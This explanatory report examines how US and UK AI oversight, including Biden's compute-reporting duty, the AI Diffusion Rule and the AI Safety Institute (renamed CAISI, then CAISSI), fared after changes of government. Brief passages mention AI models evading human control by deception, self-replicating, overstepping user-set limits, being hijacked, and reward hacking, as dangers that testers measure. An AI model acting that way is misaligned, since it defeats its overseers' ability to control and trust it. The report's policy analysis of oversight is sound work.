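# How well government AI oversight bodies and reporting rules survive changes of administration

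## How AI oversight is set up in law and how each form can be undone

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work public bodies do to learn what AI developers are building, test the most capable current models (frontier models) and enforce any rules that apply to companies. The United States and the United Kingdom set up most of their oversight in 2023 and 2024, largely without new laws. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies. One of its provisions required developers to report very large training runs to the government. Within a week each country had announced an AI Safety Institute, a body of technical staff who evaluate frontier models.

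Then both countries changed government. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second presidency, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order by signature, which ended the reporting duty. The US institute survived the change but was renamed. Its parent, the Commerce Department, made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

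Congress had not put the reporting duty or the institute into statute, which only a later law can repeal. Trump cancelled the reports, and his Commerce secretary could have closed the institute about as easily but kept it. The legal form of an oversight body determines who can end it, how many steps that takes, and how much time opponents get, but whether it survives also depends on what the new officials want.

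### Why a gap in oversight does lasting damage

One argument for permanent oversight is that people may gradually come to accept worsening AI behaviour as normal. Standing checks work against this drift by repeating the same measurement on each new model and keeping the results.

Suppose an office gives every new model the same 200 tasks and counts how often the model oversteps the limits its users set. It finds 2% in one spring, 3% that autumn and 5% the next spring. Neither increase is alarming on its own, but with all three figures the office can see that the rate more than doubled in a year. Now suppose instead that a new government closes the office after the first measurement, and a later one reopens it with new staff, who use new tasks and find 8%. The models may have got worse, the tasks may have got harder, or the new staff may count differently. If the developers have withdrawn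 the old models, nobody can retest them to find out. People will probably accept 8% as normal for AI.

AI tests go out of date quickly, so even an office that never closes has to replace them, which breaks its long series of results. The usual remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same model to get a conversion between them, but this requires an office that still has the old test and people who know how to run it. A compute register (a list of who trained which models, and with how much computation) is also damaged when reporting stops, because restarting the reports doesn't automatically recover the missing years.

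### The US forms, from weakest to strongest

A president can issue an executive order alone, but needs authority for it from the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress delegated power. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, notes that an order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes or changes it. A later president can normally revoke or change it at once, without consulting anyone. Drafts usually go through the White House budget office and the Justice Department under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, but there is no penalty for skipping it.

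Executive orders can therefore be reversed each time the presidency changes party. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one that made federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush signed it in April 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009. Transition teams can draft orders before the inauguration, so a reversal can come within hours of it. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda at once, including Biden's orders on AI, COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank.

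Revoking an order does not undo what agencies did under it. Each action stands until someone reverses it through the process that applies to it, so Trump also told two of his policy directors to review all such actions and rescind or replace them where appropriate. Revocation also leaves in place the statutory power behind the order, so a later president can sign a similar one. No order can change a statute. When Trump directed agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", the instruction covered only official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

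Congress can make an order harder to undo by codifying it (writing its terms into statute). It did this with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia. As Richards explains, a president who wants to lift those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute.

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, is weaker still in one respect because it binds only federal agencies. OMB's director signs it, and a later director can withdraw it or replace it with another memorandum without having to seek public comment first. If a statute requires OMB to issue guidance on a subject, the director can rewrite the guidance but can't lawfully withdraw it without a replacement.

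A cabinet secretary can create an office under the general power to organise the department, and a successor can rename, move, merge or close it by internal decision. Civil service rules slow dismissals and members of Congress may object, but neither legally prevents these changes. Such an office usually cannot compel companies to act unless it relies on an existing statute.

A proposed rule is the first public stage of an agency regulation. The agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. A proposal is not binding, and a new administration can drop it by not finishing it. New presidents routinely tell agencies on their first day to hold unfinished rules.

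A final rule is much harder to remove. It has legal force, and under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 an agency that wants to repeal one must generally go through the steps it took to make it:

1. It publishes the proposed repeal with its reasons.
2. It takes comments from the public and answers the significant ones.
3. It publishes a final decision, which opponents can challenge in court.

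Courts examine an agency's reasons for repealing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without an adequate explanation. In 2009 the Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. A repeal often takes a year or more, not counting any lawsuit. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency responds to public comments. It has the same legal force as other final rules and generally needs the same steps to repeal, but opponents can challenge the agency's justification for not taking comments first.

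The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quicker way to undo recent rules, through a resolution that needs only simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Once a rule is struck down this way, the agency can't reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new statute allows it. Rules from roughly the last 60 working days of a Congress's final session can still be struck down in the next Congress, so an administration that finishes a rule late in its last year may leave it open to repeal by its opponents.

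Passing or repealing a federal statute requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Statutes offer the strongest protection short of the Constitution, but how much they protect depends on the drafting. A secretary cannot lawfully close an office that Congress says the secretary "shall" maintain, but can close one that the secretary "may" maintain. A statute can also create a duty but leave its funding to each year's budget, or set its own expiry date. State legislatures can pass AI laws too, but Congress can displace them with federal law (preemption) even when the state wants to keep them.

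### The UK equivalents

The UK institute, called the AI Security Institute since 2025, was set up as a unit inside a department, which is an informal kind of government body. Ministers can create and close such units, and the prime minister can move them between departments. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. Two days later, the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that he was splitting up the science and technology department and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office. The move needed no vote in Parliament.

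An arm's-length body has more freedom from ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* divides these bodies into executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments, according to how much freedom from ministerial control each needs to do its job. Many public bodies have their own boards and chief executives, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, says some are tasked with criticising the government when appropriate. Creating an arm's-length body is deliberately slow. Under the UK government's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, departments should propose one only as a last resort, and Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury must agree before anyone announces it.

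Ministers can close such a body themselves if they set it up administratively, but abolishing one that Parliament created generally requires legislation. Even abolition by legislation can be quick when a government is determined. Foster (2016) reported in *Tidying of the quangos* that over 190 public bodies disappeared in the parliament after 2010, while more than 160 others merged into fewer than 70. The Public Bodies Act 2011 helped by letting ministers abolish or merge listed bodies by order.

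An Act of Parliament is the strongest legal basis for AI oversight in the UK, but it gives less protection than a US statute. The governing party normally commands the House of Commons, there is no president to veto a repeal, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. A new government with a solid majority can therefore repeal its predecessor's Act if it is willing to spend the parliamentary time. The Act mainly ensures that repeal involves a public debate and a recorded vote.

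### Weakening a body without abolishing it

Abolishing an oversight body draws attention and opposition, so a government that dislikes the body has reasons to keep it but take away what makes it useful.

Cutting funds is the oldest way to undo an oversight body. Congress sets US budgets, but a small office usually depends on a share of its parent agency's funds, which the agency's leaders can shrink. Congress can also cut off the money itself. Richards cites appropriations laws from 1997 to 2009 that barred spending on a legal unit under a 1943 Roosevelt order, without repealing the order. Staff cuts work faster than budget cuts and last longer, since evaluators who leave for industry may not return when funding is restored.

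Leaders can also leave the director's post empty, so that nobody has the standing to resist instructions or argue for funds. They can change the remit, for example from testing models for danger to promoting exports, while keeping the name and staff, or they can stop publication. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the US institute had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, though nobody had abolished it.

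For rules, the equivalent is non-enforcement, where the rule stays on the books but leaders tell officials not to apply it. US courts rarely intervene, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that an agency's decision not to enforce is presumptively unreviewable. But the general time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a later administration may still pursue companies for conduct that its predecessor ignored.

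Postponing a start date has much the same effect but takes more procedure. US courts have generally treated an open-ended delay of a final rule as a change to the rule, which needs notice and comment. Changing a start date set by statute requires another statute, unless the legislature gave officials power over the date. Many UK Acts take effect only when a minister makes regulations to start them, so a new government can leave its predecessor's provisions dormant for years.

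### Five measures of durability

Durability means how much of a body or rule remains after a change of government, not just whether it survives, because a body can keep its name but lose its purpose. The table applies five measures of durability to an invented Model Testing Office with 60 staff. By regulation, the office received every frontier model before release, tested about eight a year and published each result.

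| Measure | Meaning | The invented office after a change of government |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The body or rule still stands in recognisable form | It has a new name and the same premises: existence intact |
| Legal duty | Someone still has an obligation that the law can enforce | The agency repeals the regulation, and companies now send models if they wish: duty gone |
| Function | The work itself continues | Staff test two models a year and spend the rest of their time on guidance: function reduced |
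| Capacity | The body has the money, skilled staff, computing power and access to do the work | Staff fall from 60 to 15: capacity badly reduced |
| Independence | Staff reach and publish findings without clearance from people with a stake in them | Results go to the White House first, and none appear in public: independence lost |

An office can decline on one measure without declining on the others. It might keep its legal duty but lose the staff to carry it out, or lose the duty and keep testing because companies find the tests useful. Function matters most for tracking drift, since only repeated measurement produces a record. Function is also hard to judge from outside once publication stops, so a loss of independence that ends publication can hide losses on the other measures.

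### The governments involved

- 20 January 2021: Joe Biden, a Democrat, becomes US president.
- 25 October 2022: Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, becomes UK prime minister. The UK institute dates from his government.
- 5 July 2024: Keir Starmer of the Labour Party replaces Sunak after a general election.
- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeds Biden.
- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) recorded. Labour stays in power, so this is a change of prime minister without a change of party.
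- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto, and according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) almost any bill will still need his support to become law.

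## The US compute-reporting rule: created by order in 2023, revoked in 2025

The US duty to report large training runs lasted 448 days. Trump ended it while the Commerce Department was still working on the regulation that would have given the duty its own legal force. The department publicly described only one collection of reports, a compulsory survey.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make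 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to report on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
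- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they kept the weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model do harm, and what the company did about the problems.

Biden wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the US institute, to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run those tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had no results to report.

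Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model themselves. The requirement therefore covered cloud companies that rent out their chips.

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so Biden used the amount of computation as a stand-in. The thresholds below were to apply until the Commerce secretary set others. The right-hand column assumes a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, runs at about that speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

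| What triggered a report | Threshold | In chips of 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | 100,000 chips for 11.6 days at peak speed |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | 1,000 chips for 28 hours at peak speed |
| Owning or building a cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast internal links | 100,000 chips |

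A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would need 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. At peak speed, it would reach the threshold for a general model, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training never runs at peak, and at 40% of peak the same run would take 29 days.

The model and cluster thresholds worked independently. A developer with 25,000 H100 chips had no cluster to report, but could pass the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 46 days at peak speed. Biden's order did not specify the arithmetic precision for measuring a cluster's speed. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so it was unclear whether a cluster of 50,000 H100s had to be reported.

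Few models came close to the general threshold at first. Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the order within days and gave GPT-4 as an example of the highly capable general-purpose models policymakers had in mind (CNAS, 2023). Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

### The Defense Production Act and the objections to using it

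Biden needed statutory authority for the reporting requirement and used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so the president could ensure that industry supplied the country's defence. Section 705 lets the president require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress has specified that this includes information for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

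The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, holds this power and routinely uses it to survey firms about employment, production and supply chains. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS explained why it should survey AI developers too. Makers of aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS argued that they would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know which US companies could supply such models, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and whether they were reliable enough for military products, where an error could kill someone. BIS also wanted the government to prepare for adversaries using similar models to develop weapons.

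Conservative critics of the order, including some Republican lawmakers, objected that Biden was turning a law about production into a law about AI safety. The text of section 705 gives this objection some support, because the power exists to administer the Defense Production Act, which is about supply. Asking how many chips a company owns is plainly about industrial capacity, but asking whether its model can copy itself is much harder to justify on that basis. If the danger of misuse by foreign enemies is enough to justify it, officials could use the same reasoning to question the makers of almost any hazardous product. Critics could also point out that Congress wrote of "industry studies", whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports.

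BIS had reasonable replies. Section 705 is broadly worded and leaves much to the president's discretion, and the studies clause adds to the power without limiting it. The power also only let BIS ask questions, not delay a model or license a developer, so the comparison with a safety regulator is weaker than the critics suggested. The argument for collecting training plans and cluster sizes looks strong, but the argument for collecting red-team results looks open to challenge. No court ruled on either before Trump revoked the order.

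Trump's revocation of the order did not change the Act. But most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress extends it, which it does every few years. The extension in force when Biden signed his order ran to 30 September 2025. A president could therefore bring the reports back under section 705 only while that section is in force.

### One survey and an unfinished regulation

The 90-day deadline in Biden's order fell on 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. It did not need to issue a regulation first, because the Defense Production Act also allows the government to demand information by other means.

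The companies' answers are not public. The Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS later wrote that it had collected information in response to the order, and it made special arrangements for companies that had completed the survey, so at least some companies responded. In September 2024 it estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and it considered the threshold for models to be higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Hardly any finished model was over that threshold, so officials would mostly have learned about plans, security and clusters from the survey.

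BIS released its proposal for regular reports on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), and the Federal Register published it two days later. The system would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months.
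2. BIS would send questions about training, security, red-team results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If a notification or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix it. Requests for clarification would allow seven days.
4. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop writing to BIS.

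The six-month horizon was the most useful part because BIS would have learned of a large run before it began and could have compared companies' plans with what they later did. The draft also closed a gap by defining training to include fine-tuning, the further training developers do after the main run.

BIS kept the thresholds of 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the minimum speed of the links within a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that one multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

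BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the regulation. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. BIS then had 101 days before the inauguration to read the comments, answer the important ones, get White House clearance and publish a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and BIS never finalised it. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal or left it dormant, but the legal effect is the same.

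### What revocation undid and what it left

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to the White House (Newsday, 2025). In Executive Order 14148, his administration cited inflation and the burden of climate regulation, among other general reasons, for discarding Biden's policies, but gave no reason specific to AI.

Three days later, Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. He told his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto, the venture capitalist David Sacks, to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If a repeal would take time, officials were to give companies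 every available exemption in the meantime.

A White House fact sheet credited this second order with the revocation, which had already happened on 20 January. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025) correctly places the repeal first, followed by an order directing the reviews.

The reviewers had no binding compute-reporting requirement to remove. BIS had not issued a final rule, the survey was a year old, and the instruction to keep collecting reports had ended when Biden's order was revoked. Ending compute reporting therefore did not require the steps needed to repeal a final rule.

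If BIS had finalized the rule, Trump's officials would have had to do more work to undo it, but it might not have lasted much longer. The Congressional Review Act allowed the new Congress to strike down rules finalized since about mid-August 2024, and BIS proposed its rule after that date. Republicans controlled both chambers in January 2025 and could have used the Act, which would also have barred BIS from reissuing a similar rule. Because BIS did not finalize the rule in 2024, a future administration may be freer to try again.

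Trump also left another possible basis for reporting in place. Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. He relied on emergency economic powers and a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. In March 2025 Trump notified Congress that he had revoked Biden's AI order but that the emergency remained in effect. Congress printed his letter with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

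### Was revoking it justified?

The White House defended the January order in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and said his requirements "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership".

This complaint is hard to support as a description of the reporting duty. At most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, BIS considered all of them "well-resourced", and the work would have taken each of them a small part of one employee's year. None of them needed permission to train or release anything. The complaint may fit other parts of Biden's order better, since the order ran to 36 pages of the Federal Register and gave instructions to agencies across the government. The fact sheet contains no separate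 argument about the reports.

A better argument against the duty was that collecting the information created a security risk. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should store it. A file containing the locations of the largest US clusters, the security measures around the most valuable models and those models' dangerous capabilities would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The seriousness of this objection depends on how well BIS would have protected the file, which nobody outside the government can judge.

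Other critics attacked the thresholds. Omaar (2024) objected to them in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, any threshold that catches only the most capable models one year will miss equally capable ones a few years later. A very large model may also be harmless. These problems are a good reason to revise the threshold often, as Biden told the Commerce secretary to do, or to add a test of capability. They are a weaker reason to stop collecting reports, because a report takes little effort and is meant to show officials which models deserve a closer look.

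The main argument for keeping the duty to report finished models is that it ended just as it was about to apply to one. In September 2024, practically every model in use was below the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, and Grok 4 that July. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public evidence about chips and training time, puts Grok 3 at roughly four times the threshold and Grok 4 at about five times. xAI has not published a full count that would confirm these estimates, but the argument holds even if they are only roughly right.

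Musk announced in early January 2025 that xAI had completed the main phase of Grok 3's training, so most of the work took place while Biden's order was in force. It is not publicly known whether xAI told BIS about the training. If the quarterly system had been running, xAI would have had to file a notification on 15 January, five days before Trump took office.

Without the reporting duty, the federal government depends on what developers choose to tell it. In June 2026, Trump issued an order on voluntary testing of frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Voluntary testing lets officials examine models that developers agree to submit, but it doesn't reveal training runs that developers choose not to disclose. The 10^26 threshold outlived Biden's order because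 state legislators copied it into their own laws.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: still law, but not enforced

In the last week of Biden's presidency, BIS did complete a major AI regulation, but it covered exports. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) was an interim final rule that took effect on 13 January 2025. It would require a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers and destinations. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, again using 10^26 training operations as the threshold. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule aimed to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the US and allied countries.

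Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Biden-era rule on AI export controls. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. Chip makers had lobbied against the rule, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) names Nvidia among the opponents.

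A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules in force. The following month, Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, complained to BIS's advisers at a meeting, "Either fix it or don't," according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She advised exporters to obey the rule as published. This was cautious but sensible, since officials could go back on a promise not to enforce it.

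Non-enforcement also raised doubts about an older rule. In November 2023 BIS had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a different section of the export regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed as well. In May 2026, a year after the press release, BIS answered that the older requirement had applied throughout and that non-enforcement covered only exports to other destinations and other companies, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. During that year, some exporters had not known whether they needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned firms, the kind of sale both administrations most wanted to control.

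In November 2025 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the plan to rescind did not count because it was not yet a final action, but that the decision to stop enforcing did, so BIS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. A GAO opinion can't force an agency to act, and BIS gave no sign that it would comply. The opinion still matters for other rules, because it gives members of Congress grounds to demand a vote when an administration sets a rule aside by announcement.

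A year after Warren's request, the Diffusion Rule had still not been formally repealed. BIS had published a plan to rescind portions of it and replace them with something more streamlined. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In mid-2026, lawyers at Miller & Chevalier (2026) were still telling clients that the Diffusion Rule was formally in place but that BIS was not enforcing it.

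BIS published the repeal of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after the press release. The repeal was part of a new interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the repealed provisions: the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, and the special exceptions and authorisations that came with them. The Diffusion Rule had formally been in force for 22 months, but BIS wrote in the new rule that it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

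The replacement may not be simpler. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, Macau or embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's reporting duty, and at peak speed that many chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company. In The Legal 500, a law firm titled its 2026 piece on the change *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*.

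The usual legal protections for final rules do little to explain the 18-month delay. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can change them without first asking for comments, and opponents have little chance in court. BIS could have published a one-page repeal in May 2025. Republicans in Congress could also have struck the rule down that spring, but that would have barred similar rules, which an administration planning its own chip controls may not have wanted.

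The more likely cause is that officials could not agree on what should come next. When BIS issued the new rule, it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The new rule rests on the same export statute as the old one, so a later administration that has agreed on its own policy could repeal it in a day.

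## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The US institute had less legal protection than the reporting duty, because neither Congress nor Biden's order had created it. The order assigned tasks to NIST, and in November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to carry them out. Trump's revocation of the order therefore cancelled the instructions behind much of the institute's work but did not abolish the institute. His officials harmed it far more in 2026 than in the months after they took office.

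### First tasks, money and testing agreements

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. That April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added five senior staff, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. One was Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on language model alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) described his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models for dangers to national security.

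Kelly's staff did research, evaluated models and wrote guidelines for other evaluators. Their tasks under Biden's order included red-teaming and watermarking, which marks images or text as made by AI. They also ran a consortium of more than 200 members, including universities, unions and nonprofits, and agreed to work with the UK institute.

The institute was short of money from the start. In April 2024 NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of Biden's order. The institute's allocation was still only $10 million a year in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute has between an eighth and a sixth of its UK counterpart's budget, depending on whether the loan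 is included.

The institute could not make a developer hand over a model. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let its staff test the companies' models before release, according to *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. A timeline by the EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki, dates both agreements to 29 August 2024. They were voluntary, so a company could have stopped cooperating without breaking the law. The agreements soon led to joint evaluations by the US and UK institutes, which published one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

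### Surviving the change of government

On Trump's first day back in office, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires and transfers, who have weaker job protection than other civil servants. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that dismissing them would have threatened the institute's existence. The dismissals did not happen, and the personnel office later added a paragraph to the memo saying that it was not ordering any.

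The administration changed 14 months after the institute's founding, when nearly all its staff were new and therefore easiest to dismiss. Any young public body has this weakness. The same memo would have done much less damage to an agency whose staff had ten years' service.

Kelly left in early February 2025, and Reuters reported that Trump's plans for the institute were unclear. The institute did not take part in that month's AI summit in Paris. It narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

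Support from both parties probably helped to save it, since Axios noted that Republicans as well as Democrats considered its work important. Ball also defended it in terms that suited the new administration, arguing that the government should know whether a frontier model could help a determined attacker cause a catastrophe, and that officials who closed the institute would have to rebuild that ability elsewhere. He blamed much of the hostility on the Biden administration's use of "AI safety" for everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to existential risk. Most of the institute's staff worried about catastrophes, he wrote, and he knew of nothing they had published that he would call "woke". Ball joined the White House soon afterwards and helped to write its AI Action Plan.

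### From safety to standards: June 2025

On 29 May 2025, Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. On 3 June, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. This describes the institute poorly, because it had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

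The table compares the institute's work in 2024 with the list of tasks Lutnick's department gave it in June 2025. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science policy, reproduced part of that list.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance AI safety through research, evaluation and guidelines | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Testing kept, safety dropped as the stated aim |
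| Partners | Developers, plus a consortium that included universities, unions and nonprofits | Developers and private evaluators, under voluntary agreements | Universities and civil society dropped from the mission |
| Dangers | Threats to national security, but also synthetic content | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Foreign models | Not among its main tasks | Look for backdoors, covert behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Added |
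| Work abroad | Cooperation with the UK and other countries' institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and secure US dominance of standards | Turned from cooperation towards competition |

Supporters and critics read this list differently. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the list as the old core mission under a new name. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that the institute had stopped working with academics and civil society to advance the science of AI safety and now served industry.

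MacKenzie is right about the testing, which matters most for noticing drift. Oduro is right that the people affected by AI had lost a formal place in the work, but her account shows that this began under Biden. At a workshop in November 2023, she asked for civil society's concerns to run through all of the consortium's working groups. That did not happen, and the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

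The narrower 2025 list of dangers does not mention the evasion of human control, at least for American models, though Biden's order had named it as a danger. Because "such as" introduces the list, staff can still study the topic, and they have. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a model that is carrying out a task, and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. But a director who wanted to stop this work could cite the mission statement as a reason.

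### The AI Action Plan and the Chinese models

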